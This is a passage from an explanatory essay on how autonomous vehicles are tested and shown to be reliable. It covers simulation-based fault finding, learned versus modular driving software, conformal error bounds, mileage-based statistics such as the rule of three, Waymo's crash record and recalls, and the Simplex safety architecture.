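Simulation is still very good at finding faults. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a program that generates driving scenarios and checks them for collisions and traffic offences. Its tests revealed 34 bugs: 18 in Autoware, 13 in a simpler driving program called Behavior Agent, and three in the simulator CARLA itself. Developers already knew of only one of the Autoware bugs. False alarms do little harm in this kind of work, because someone can examine the recording or repeat the test on a track.

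The number of failures a search finds is a poor measure of how often the vehicle will fail. In the experiment with Pylot, the prediction module caused 57 of the 75 single-module failures that BehAVExplor found, but only 17 of the 51 that AVFuzzer found, even though both searches used the same driving program and starting scenarios. Wang and colleagues then built a search that concentrates on one module at a time. It found about 217 single-module failures, compared with 79 for the best older method, although Pylot had not become any more dangerous.

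To estimate how often a vehicle will fail, developers need two numbers for each kind of situation: how often it occurs on the road, *p*, and how likely the vehicle is to fail in it, *u*. The overall failure rate is the sum over all situations:

*R* = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*u*₃ + …

A simulator can help estimate *u*, but *p* has to come from observing real traffic. A search for failures leaves out *p* by design, because its purpose is to find situations where *u* is high, however rare.

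The 2 per cent of unsafe tests in the pedestrian experiment has the same limitation. The researchers drew each value evenly from its range, so a hesitation after 4 metres was as likely as one after 7. Suppose all the unsafe tests were among the third in which the pedestrian hesitated within 5 metres, so that 6 per cent of that third were unsafe. If 90 per cent of real pedestrians who hesitate do so within 5 metres, the unsafe rate would be 5.4 per cent. If only 10 per cent do, it would be 0.6 per cent. The two rates differ by a factor of nine, although the car and the simulator are the same.

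The simulator's errors add to the uncertainty, especially its errors about tests that look safe, because there are so many of those tests. If 62.5 per cent of the tests that look unsafe in simulation and 1 in 15 of those that look safe are unsafe in reality, the true rate of unsafe runs is nearly 8 per cent, and more than four-fifths of those runs come from tests that looked safe in simulation. The 1 in 15 figure may be too high, because 10 of the 15 runs behind it repeated tests that the researchers had picked for being close to failure. None of the five runs of clearly safe tests was unsafe. If no test that looks safe in simulation fails in reality, the true rate is about 1.3 per cent.

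Those five runs are too few to decide between the two figures. To be 95 per cent confident that clearly safe tests turn out unsafe less than once in 100 runs, the researchers would need about 300 runs, all of them safe. Testing one pedestrian at one junction that many times would take 50 to 75 hours on the track, at 10 to 15 minutes a run.

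## What changes when driving is learned from data?

Stanley's developers could trace its phantom obstacles to a height rule they had written. A module that learns to recognise pedestrians contains no such rule. Its developers collect examples, such as camera images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the module until it gets most of the examples right.

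### Where the behaviour is stored

Take a module with only one such number, *w*. When a car is *e* metres off its path, the module steers it back by an angle of

*φ* = *we*

An engineer who writes this module chooses *w*. To learn it instead, the engineer records human drivers and has a computer find the value that brings the formula closest to what they did, measured by the sum of the squared differences. Suppose one driver steered back by 2 degrees when half a metre off the path, and another by 5 degrees when 1 metre off. The best value is

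*w* = (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 5) / (0.5² + 1²) = 4.8 degrees per metre

The code only multiplies the car's distance from the path, in metres, by 4.8 to get the steering angle in degrees. How the car drives depends on that number, which was learned from the drivers' examples. At 3 metres off the path, the module will steer by 14.4 degrees, although no example shows what a driver would do there.

A neural network is a much larger formula of this kind. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes ALVINN, a 1989 network that steered a vehicle directly from a camera and a laser range finder. It had 1,217 inputs, 29 middle units and 46 outputs. If every input connects to every middle unit, and every middle unit to every output, the network contains about 36,600 adjustable numbers. Anyone who has these numbers can calculate the steering command for a given image, but cannot tell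 by reading them which images will produce a bad command.

### Who uses which design in 2026

Developers can use learning for one module or for the whole task of driving.

| Design | What passes between the parts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Written modules | Quantities people have defined, such as an object's position and speed | Alice in 2007 |
| Modular stack with learned modules | The same kinds of quantity | Autoware, Apollo |
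| Several networks trained together | Numbers whose meaning comes from training, sometimes with a list of objects as well | Waymo, the research system UniAD |
| A single network from sensors to driving | Nothing that people have defined | Tesla, Wayve, Waabi |

The last row follows Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), but the boundaries are blurred. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, in which the error in the final driving decision is used to adjust every part of the system. A system trained this way can still have distinct parts. The same article notes that Wayve's diagram of its supposedly single network includes a "safety expert sub-system".

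Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driving software with three main parts. One combines data from the cameras, lasers and radar, another interprets unusual scenes, and a third uses the output of both to predict how other road users will move and plan a path. The parts exchange learned numbers, but the software also produces explicit objects and road features that engineers can check.

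Autoware is moving in the same direction. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) describes it as modular, with a roadmap towards end-to-end driving. The paper also cites a version that connects Autoware's planning module to Alpamayo, a model from the chip company Nvidia. The Autoware Foundation also has its own end-to-end model, though *AutoE2E* (2026) lists a paper on closed-loop driving only as planned work.

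### If we could predict it, would we simply program it?

Lin and colleagues doubted that anyone could predict with reasonable certainty what a robot would learn. If we could, they argued, "we would simply program the robot in the first place".

Developers often turn to learning because they can't write the rules. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has explained the company's move away from a modular design by saying that "codifying human values was really difficult". Networks also learn rules that nobody wanted. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) examines a learned planner that has to pull out around obstacles when there is oncoming traffic. The further the researchers turned the simulated car towards the other lane, the higher the speed the planner chose. It had learned to use the car's own angle as a sign that the road was clear, presumably because cars in the training examples had already found a gap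 by the time they began to pull out.

But the argument assumes that predicting what a robot will learn means being able to write it down exactly. In the steering example, the two drivers steered by 4 and 5 degrees per metre, and the method always gives a value between the lowest and highest in the examples. An engineer could have predicted before training that the result would be between 4 and 5, and would still have let the computer work out the exact value, 4.8.

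Nobody can set such simple limits on the numbers in a large network, but developers can measure how often the network is wrong. If a detector misses the pedestrian in 200 of 10,000 images that were not used to train it, its miss rate on similar images is probably between 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. This prediction is useful even if nobody can say what the 200 images have in common.

Researchers can sometimes also prove limits on how a learned system will behave. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned controller for Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a car too weak to climb a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The controller has only about 340 numbers, and no programmer wrote its rules. Earlier work had proved that it gets the car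 to the top from a range of starting positions, provided it receives the exact position and speed.

Developers also use learning when they already have a program that can drive. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) trained a network called BevAD to imitate PDM-lite, a hand-written program that drives in the CARLA simulator. PDM-lite relies on information that only the simulator can supply. BevAD had to produce similar driving from camera images alone, which nobody knew how to program.

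Holtz and colleagues also trained their network on five sets of examples, each about twice as large as the one before. With the better of two planner designs, each increase in data raised the share of test routes completed successfully by roughly the same amount. After the first few sets, someone could have forecast the next score fairly well, but could not have told from the scores which skills the network was about to acquire. For example, it needed more data before it learned to make way for an emergency vehicle coming up from behind.

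Lin and colleagues' worry about robots that learn from experience is more serious if a vehicle keeps learning on the road, as Stanley did with its camera. Waymo says it instead retrains its software from recorded and simulated driving and tests the new version before putting it on the road. Developers who do this can examine what training produced rather than predict it, but they still have to predict how the software will behave in situations they have not tested.

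### Do interaction failures disappear with the interfaces?

Alice got stuck because its planner chose paths that its controller could not follow. Training the two together might have prevented this, since a path the van couldn't follow would have led to bad driving, and training would have adjusted the planner.

Research systems still have this problem. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that planners that output a path get lower closed-loop scores when a separate controller follows it, because the planners learn from recorded paths without regard to what the controller can follow. Interfaces also discard information. Kapse notes that a detection module typically passes on only a box and a label for each object, so the planner never receives the rest of the scene. The usual argument for end-to-end designs, given in *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), is that richer connections preserve this information and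 limit the build-up of errors.

Some closed-loop results support that case. *ETA* (2025) observes that modular and hybrid systems trailed end-to-end ones on the second version of CARLA's public leaderboard, although there were few entries and all scored very low. In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025), the end-to-end system TF++ had the best scores of eight planners in several kinds of traffic scenario, including negotiating with other traffic. BevAD completed 72.7 per cent of the 220 short routes in Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA tests, compared with 16.4 per cent for UniAD. That gap shows how quickly end-to-end systems have improved, but it is little evidence about modular ones, because both systems are end-to-end and they learned from different examples. *Comfortably Stuck* also criticises how Bench2Drive scores driving.

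Other comparisons favour hand-written planners. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) connected sixteen textbook planners to UniAD's perception and compared them with UniAD's own planner, which had learned from human driving. All received the same imperfect information and sent their paths to the same controller. Nine of the sixteen drove better than the learned planner in closed loop. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a rule-based planner that received the true positions of objects got through 89.7 per cent of the test situations without an at-fault collision, a stall or another failure, against 56.8 per cent for a learned one. When the researchers gave both planners improved detections from three detectors, the rule-based planner's results improved with all three, but the learned planner's improved with only two.

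These results concern which design drives better. Finding out whether interaction failures still occur inside a network requires looking at how its parts affect one another, as Holtz and colleagues did. In their network, the perception part turns six camera images into a grid of cells showing the surroundings from above, and the planning part reads the grid. They hid the cells at the far left and right and merged the others into larger patches, so that less detail reached the planning part.

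| Cells or patches the planner received | Routes completed successfully | Average error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| 100 × 60 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
| 50 × 30 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| 25 × 15 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| 20 × 12 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

A fine grid helps a network locate objects, but here it made the driving worse. Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner had memorised irrelevant landmarks from the training routes. Hiding the outer cells from an already trained planner, with no other change, raised its success rate from 36.4 to 41.4 per cent, which supports their explanation. This is effectively an interaction failure, and it barely showed in the error on recorded drives.

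Two studies found that learned driving systems can detect a hazard but fail to react properly to it. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) analysed simulated collisions of two end-to-end systems. In about 96 per cent of them, the system had detected the other vehicle beforehand. A vehicle counted as detected if the system found it at least half the time; with a stricter threshold of 70 per cent, the share was still about 90 per cent. The researchers attribute the collisions to planning. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) compared pairs of scenes that differed only in whether an obstacle was present. The network's planned path ran into the obstacle in 58 per cent of scenes at places seen in training and 65 per cent at new ones, and its behaviour got worse in closed loop.

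The first of these studies could separate detection failures from planning failures only because both systems still output a list of detected objects. Without such a list, the same collisions could only be classed as failures of the whole network. A count of interaction bugs would be zero however the car drove, because there would be no modules to interact.

Training the parts together seems to prevent interaction failures caused by people defining an interface badly. But one part can still depend on another in ways that fail on the road, and engineers have no written assumption to check. So I expect failures like Alice's to be rarer but harder to explain.

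None of these experiments tested a commercial vehicle. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also rejects the opposite extreme, many small specialised modules, as "modular spaghetti". It gives no figures for either comparison, and as Axios points out, a demanding standard favours Waymo, which has the most driverless experience.

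### What can be guaranteed about learned perception?

A method called conformal prediction gives an error bound that holds with a stated probability, and it works without any knowledge of what happens inside the network. Suppose engineers drive 99 runs that they did not use for training and record the largest perception error in each. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest as the bound. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its error is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions: below all the others, between the first and second, and so on up to above them all. In 95 of those positions it is within the bound. In general, for *N* runs and a permitted failure rate of *α*, the bound is the error at position

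*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

To predict where the car will go, Geng and colleagues combine the bound on the error in the car's estimate with reachability analysis, which computes every state the car could reach if the error stays within the bound. If none of those states touches a wall, the car avoids the wall with at least the probability that the error stays within the bound.

Perception errors are larger in some places than in others, so the researchers divide the car's possible positions into regions and give each its own error bound. They also split the permitted failure rate among the regions. For example, if each of five bounds has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that any fails is at most 5 per cent.

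They tested the method on Mountain Car, this time with a network that estimates the car's position from camera images, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lasers to turn a hallway corner. They aimed for 95 per cent in both cases.

| | Mountain Car | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each run | 90 steps | 50 steps (5 seconds) |
| Runs used to set the bounds | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Further runs used as a test | 2,000 | 2,000 |
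| Test runs that stayed within the bounds | 94.7–96.1% | 96.6–97.7% |
| Time needed for the reachability analysis | 96–283 hours | 152–233 hours |

The ranges cover different ways of drawing the regions. The lowest figure is 0.3 points under 95 per cent, a shortfall that could easily arise by chance in 2,000 test runs. In Mountain Car, using seven regions instead of two cut the total size of the computed sets by more than half. For the racing car, the best version showed that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with just under 20 for an earlier method whose bounds depend on time instead of place. Both results assume that the car's wheels never slip.

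A guarantee of 95 per cent for one five-second corner is far too weak for a road vehicle. The analysis no longer applies to the other 5 per cent of runs, though the car doesn't necessarily crash in them. The method needs at least 19 runs to give any bound at 95 per cent, and at least 999,999 to give one that fails no more than once in a million runs.

The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling those used to set the bounds. Geng and colleagues trained the Mountain Car network on sharp images, then blurred the images it received during the runs to imitate poor light or a noisy sensor. The bounds still held, but the runs used to set them contained the same blur. If the bounds had been set using sharp images, the guarantee would not have covered blurred ones.

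Even under unchanged conditions, the 95 per cent is an average over all runs. Suppose 5 per cent of runs take place in fog. The bound could hold on every clear run and fail on every foggy one, and the guarantee would still be true. If a bad winter then raised the share of foggy runs to 20 per cent, the same network would meet the bound on only 80 per cent of runs.

The developers can also invalidate the bound themselves. If a new controller takes the corner on a different line, the lasers will scan the walls from different positions, and the old runs will no longer be a fair sample of the errors. The developers then have to collect new runs, even if they haven't changed the perception network.

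## How much driving shows that a vehicle is reliable?

A conformal bound comes from counting how many earlier runs stayed within it. Developers can judge a whole vehicle in a similar way, by driving it and counting its failures. They don't need to understand the program, and testing the real vehicle avoids a simulator's errors, but the method takes a great many miles.

### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle fails at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a failure is exp(−*rn*), the formula that McBride and colleagues applied to the desert races. If it has just driven *n* miles without a failure, a high rate is hard to believe, because a vehicle with a high rate would probably have failed by now. Statisticians usually reject any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they can't reject is the one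 for which

exp(−*rn*) = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 20 is very close to 3, so this gives

*r* ≈ 3 / *n*

Alice had driven itself for more than 300 miles before the 2007 qualifying event. Even if it had done so without a failure, its team could have claimed with 95 per cent confidence only that it failed no more than once per 100 miles on average. A vehicle that fails that often has a 55 per cent chance of completing the 60 miles of the final. Stanley's 418 miles without a failure supported a claim of no more than one failure per 140 miles. A vehicle with that failure rate would have a 39 per cent chance of finishing the 2005 race.

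Both vehicles could have been much better than this, because the rule only limits what a clean record can prove. The rule doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3/*n*, since that chance would depend on which rates were plausible before the test.

### How many miles for a death?

In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Motor vehicles in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no worse, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the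 required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure the rate precisely and to show that it is lower than the rate for human drivers.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
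| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The precision of a measured failure rate depends on the number of failures. After *x* failures, the margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the rate, so reducing it to 20 per cent takes 96 failures. At the rate for human drivers, 96 deaths occur in 8.8 billion miles. A safer vehicle would have to drive even further, because deaths would be rarer. But showing only that a vehicle is safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles if it is much safer.

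### What the rule takes for granted

The formula assumes that every mile is equally risky and that future miles will be like past ones. Those assumptions did not hold for Alice's 300 miles. Likewise, a fleet could drive 275 million miles on dry streets without showing how reliable it is in snow.

The rule also assumes that failures are independent. But Stanley's laser stalls came in a cluster, and in a fleet that shares one program, a single fault can affect many cars at once. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles without a certain kind of breakdown. The rule puts the rate of outbreaks at no more than about 3 per 100 million miles. But if each outbreak stops 500 cars, as many as 1,500 cars could stop over that distance.

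Finally, the vehicle has to stay the same, as Stanley did over its last 418 miles. But companies that run driverless taxis keep changing their software.

### Why software needs so much testing

Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program's faults are there from the start. Its failures look random because its surroundings supply inputs at random, and only some of these trigger a fault.

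The two NASA researchers considered systems such as aircraft controls, which might need a failure probability of no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli discuss, extrapolating from the faults already repaired would not save developers time, because the remaining faults appear more and more rarely. The program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after one repair to 0.08 per cent after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

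Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours, and they consider it impractical to test for that level of reliability. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the US road death rate in 2013 works out at 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours of driving. A car that is only as safe as a human driver therefore falls just short of ultrareliable, and a large fleet can drive far enough to test it. A car ten times safer would be well within the ultrareliable range, so by their account testing it would be impractical.

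Parnas (1985) argues in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that a few well-chosen tests are not enough for software. In traditional engineering, he writes, continuous functions describe a product's behaviour, so a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. If a bridge holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, engineers can safely infer that it will hold 15. Testers can't make the same inference about software, because the functions that describe it are not continuous, and it has far too many states to test one by one.

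A vehicle can pass two tests and fail a third whose conditions lie between theirs. Talos handled parked cars and cars moving at normal speed, but not Skynet, which was moving slowly. Parnas says that surprises occur even in well-organised programs, because people can't fully understand all the conditions that arise when the components interact.

His argument applies less strongly to a vehicle than to a missile defence system, because much of a vehicle's behaviour is continuous. He accepts that engineers can analyse a mixed system one discrete state at a time if there are few enough states. Once testers know that Talos's software has a threshold at 3 metres per second, they can test just above and below it. They can't do this with a large neural network, because nobody knows all the points where its behaviour changes abruptly.

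Testing in ordinary traffic means nobody has to infer what happens between two tests, provided the miles are a fair sample of future driving. But the rule of three then applies again, so developers would have to drive enormous distances to show that the vehicle is reliable.

### Counting what people already know

The rule of three leaves out everything developers knew before the test, including their proofs, module tests and simulations. Bayesian statistics lets them use this evidence. They first estimate how probable each failure rate is, then update these probabilities as the vehicle drives.

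For one convenient choice of starting probabilities, earlier evidence works just like clean miles already driven. If it is worth *m* miles, the limit after *n* more clean miles is

*r* ≈ 3 / (*m* + *n*)

A developer whose earlier evidence is worth 100 million miles would need only 175 million more to make the claim about deaths.

How confident we should be after a test drive depends partly on how likely we thought a fault was beforehand. Suppose a vehicle either has a fault that makes it crash once every 10 million miles on average, or never crashes. An optimistic engineer puts the probability of the fault at 10 per cent, and a sceptical one at 50 per cent. After 30 million miles without a crash, the optimist's estimate falls to 0.6 per cent and the sceptic's to 4.7 per cent. The sceptic needs another 22 million miles without a crash to become as confident as the optimist is now.

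The optimist is therefore relying on an opinion in place of 22 million miles of driving. If that opinion came from a simulator that makes dangerous drives look safe, the optimist's confidence is unjustified, and no one could tell this from the clean record. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that people can scientifically justify only fairly modest levels of reliability.

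### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is almost the same distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated a vehicle would need to drive to show its reliability in terms of deaths. They thought it impossible to drive that far before releasing a vehicle, and Waymo drove most of those miles after it had started carrying passengers.

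Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The ranges below come from the number of crashes avoided and the percentage reduction that Waymo publishes. They cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes and leave out any uncertainty in the human crash rate.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
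|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| With an airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The top row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few crashes.

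The crash rates for human drivers are a larger source of uncertainty. Drivers don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

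Comparison with the wrong crash rate can also make driverless cars look worse than they are. In 2022 the police recorded 5.9 million crashes in the United States, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so its rate should be compared with the higher figure.

Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents a study by IIHS, which US insurers fund. The researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to Collision Repair Mag, this left 64 Waymo crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its rate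 of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

The results for individual cities varied much more, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin. But Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance at the average rate for the four cities, so one crash more or fewer would have changed the result greatly. The smaller reduction in San Francisco is harder to dismiss. Waymo's own comparison shows 90 per cent fewer crashes there, but it covers a different period and counts only crashes with injuries.

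Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the reinsurance company Swiss Re led with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. Property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers in general, and injury claims were 92 per cent lower. Compared with claims for drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features, they were 86 and 90 per cent lower.

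These figures also show that Waymo's early result would have predicted its later one well. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that Waymo's researchers found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. After 271 million miles, the figure is 82 per cent, even though the company has changed its method and much of its software since the early result.

Nobody can make such a forecast for the other driverless companies, because they have to report their crashes but not how far they drive. IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

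### What about deaths?

Waymo includes deaths in its figure for serious injuries but does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US rate has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, there would be three or four deaths in 271 million miles. If a fleet drove that far without a death, this would be barely enough evidence that its death rate was below average, and a single death would make the evidence insufficient, because the true rate could then plausibly be as high as about 1.7 per 100 million miles.

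The national average is also a poor comparison because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's figures cover only city streets. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the company has mapped those streets in advance.

There is indirect evidence that Waymo's cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But the study tested the software only on crashes that human drivers had caused, so it can't show what new kinds of fatal crash the software might cause.

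### School buses, dark traffic lights and floods

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving round a stopped school bus. US drivers generally must stop and wait while a school bus's red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin had documented 19 cases, including one in which a student was still in the road. By then Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding 2 million a week.

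According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or began to stop for the bus, then set off again too early. The company, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, explained that the software was also designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. By its account, the software could determine that a waiting car was in the bus's way and should move on.

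The software had one rule to stop for the bus and another to keep out of its way, and they conflicted when stopping mattered most. This resembles the conflicts between driver-assistance functions and between Alice's braking and steering rules. An engineer could probably have foreseen the problem by comparing the two rules, without any test driving.

The company also overestimated how well its repair worked. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) quotes the company's claim that updates completed by 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after those updates. So NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had worked.

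Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. In autumn 2025, its cars committed about 1.5 violations a week in Austin. At that rate, the chance of eight school weeks without a violation would have been about 6 in a million. Something had therefore almost certainly improved, unless people had become less likely to notice or report violations.

A different problem appeared in December 2025, when Waymos stopped all over San Francisco during a power cut. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that too many requests had come in at once.

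Suppose that each of 1,000 cars normally asks for help once every ten hours, and that each request takes a worker one minute to answer. The company then receives 100 requests an hour, which two workers can handle. If every car asks once every ten minutes during a power cut, the company receives 6,000 requests an hour and needs 100 workers. No amount of ordinary driving would reveal this shortage, because the cars rarely need help at the same time on ordinary days.

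In April 2026, after the fleet had passed 200 million miles, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads the software might slow down but not stop when it detected an impassable flooded lane. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall affected 3,791 cars. Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent repair.

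NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. Waymo reported minor injuries. The regulator is examining whether the car was careful enough given the time and place, which a crash rate doesn't measure.

### How can a car be safe on average and still do this?

Most of these incidents don't affect the crash rate. A car that passes a school bus illegally without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crash. When a car blocks a road, Waymo counts a crash only if another vehicle hits the car. A fleet can therefore have a low crash rate and still break traffic laws repeatedly.

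Even failures that cause crashes can have little effect on the overall crash rate if they happen only in a rare situation. Suppose Waymo's cars met a certain situation once every 10 million miles and injured someone every time. Their injury crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, still 80 per cent below the human rate. But the situation would have caused 27 crashes in 271 million miles, and anyone who knew that the cars crashed in that situation could have predicted each of them.

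It is possible to estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear, even without knowing what they are. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Turing. If a fleet has driven *n* miles and *s* kinds of failure have each occurred exactly once, then new kinds should appear at a rate of about

*s* / *n*

The number of kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once helps to estimate how many kinds have not yet occurred, because a failure that rare could easily not have happened yet. If Waymo's logs contained 27 kinds that had each occurred once in 271 million miles, the company should expect roughly one new kind every 10 million miles. It could then estimate how many new kinds to prepare for, but not whether the next would involve a flood or a school bus. The estimate also assumes that the roads and the software stay the same.

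### What a software update does to old miles

The school-bus recall covers software that Waymo began releasing on 20 August 2025, after its cars had driven more than 100 million miles. If the fault was new in that release, the earlier miles could not have revealed it. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened earlier, but the recall report does not identify the fault in older versions.

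Strictly, each update creates a new program that has driven no miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet drove almost 4 million a week in the first half of 2026. At that pace, Waymo could show in under four weeks that a new release causes no more serious-injury crashes than human drivers, provided the release causes none in that time. Showing the same for deaths would take about 16 months, and the company would probably have replaced the release several times by then.

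Restarting the mileage count from zero is too strict for most updates. A change to the rule about buses is unlikely to affect how the car brakes for a pedestrian, so most of the old evidence remains relevant. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and points out that recent releases account for a growing share. A Bayesian analysis would still use the old miles after an update but give them less weight. The reduction depends on what the update changed, and the school-bus problem shows how a rule meant for one purpose can interfere with another.

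Waymo also treats its crash record as evidence that its process for approving releases works. This is reasonable, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many releases Waymo has approved, not how many miles they drove. If a company had released 30 versions without a serious fault, then by the rule of three, the chance of a serious fault in the next version could still be as high as about 10 per cent. If one of the 30 had contained a serious fault, the limit would be about 15 per cent.

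## Can a vehicle be kept safe without predicting everything it will do?

A driving record covers past conditions and past versions of the software. Some designers rely instead on a limit that the driving software can't override. They then have to prove only that the limit works and is enough to prevent harm.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture, the best-known design of this kind, in the 1990s to try out new control software on dangerous machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A high-performance controller, which is unverified and may be a neural network, normally drives. A safe controller performs worse but is simple enough to verify, and it may do no more than stop the machine. A runtime monitor, a separate and simpler program, tracks the vehicle and switches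 control between the two. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, in which the student drives as long as the instructor can still intervene.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early, because once the vehicle is in danger that controller may be unable to save it. Suppose the safe controller can only brake, takes 0.3 seconds to react and slows the vehicle by at least 4 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, the vehicle travels 4.5 metres before the brakes come on and 28.1 metres while braking. If the monitor checks the road ten times a second, the vehicle may travel another 1.5 metres before the next check. The monitor therefore has to switch when a stationary obstacle is about 34 metres away.

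The condition "the safe controller could still stop in time" is an invariant. The high-performance controller drives only while the condition is true, and the safe controller keeps it true after a switch. The proof doesn't depend on how the high-performance controller works, so developers can replace that controller without redoing the proof. The proof does depend on the sensors detecting the obstacle and the brakes working.

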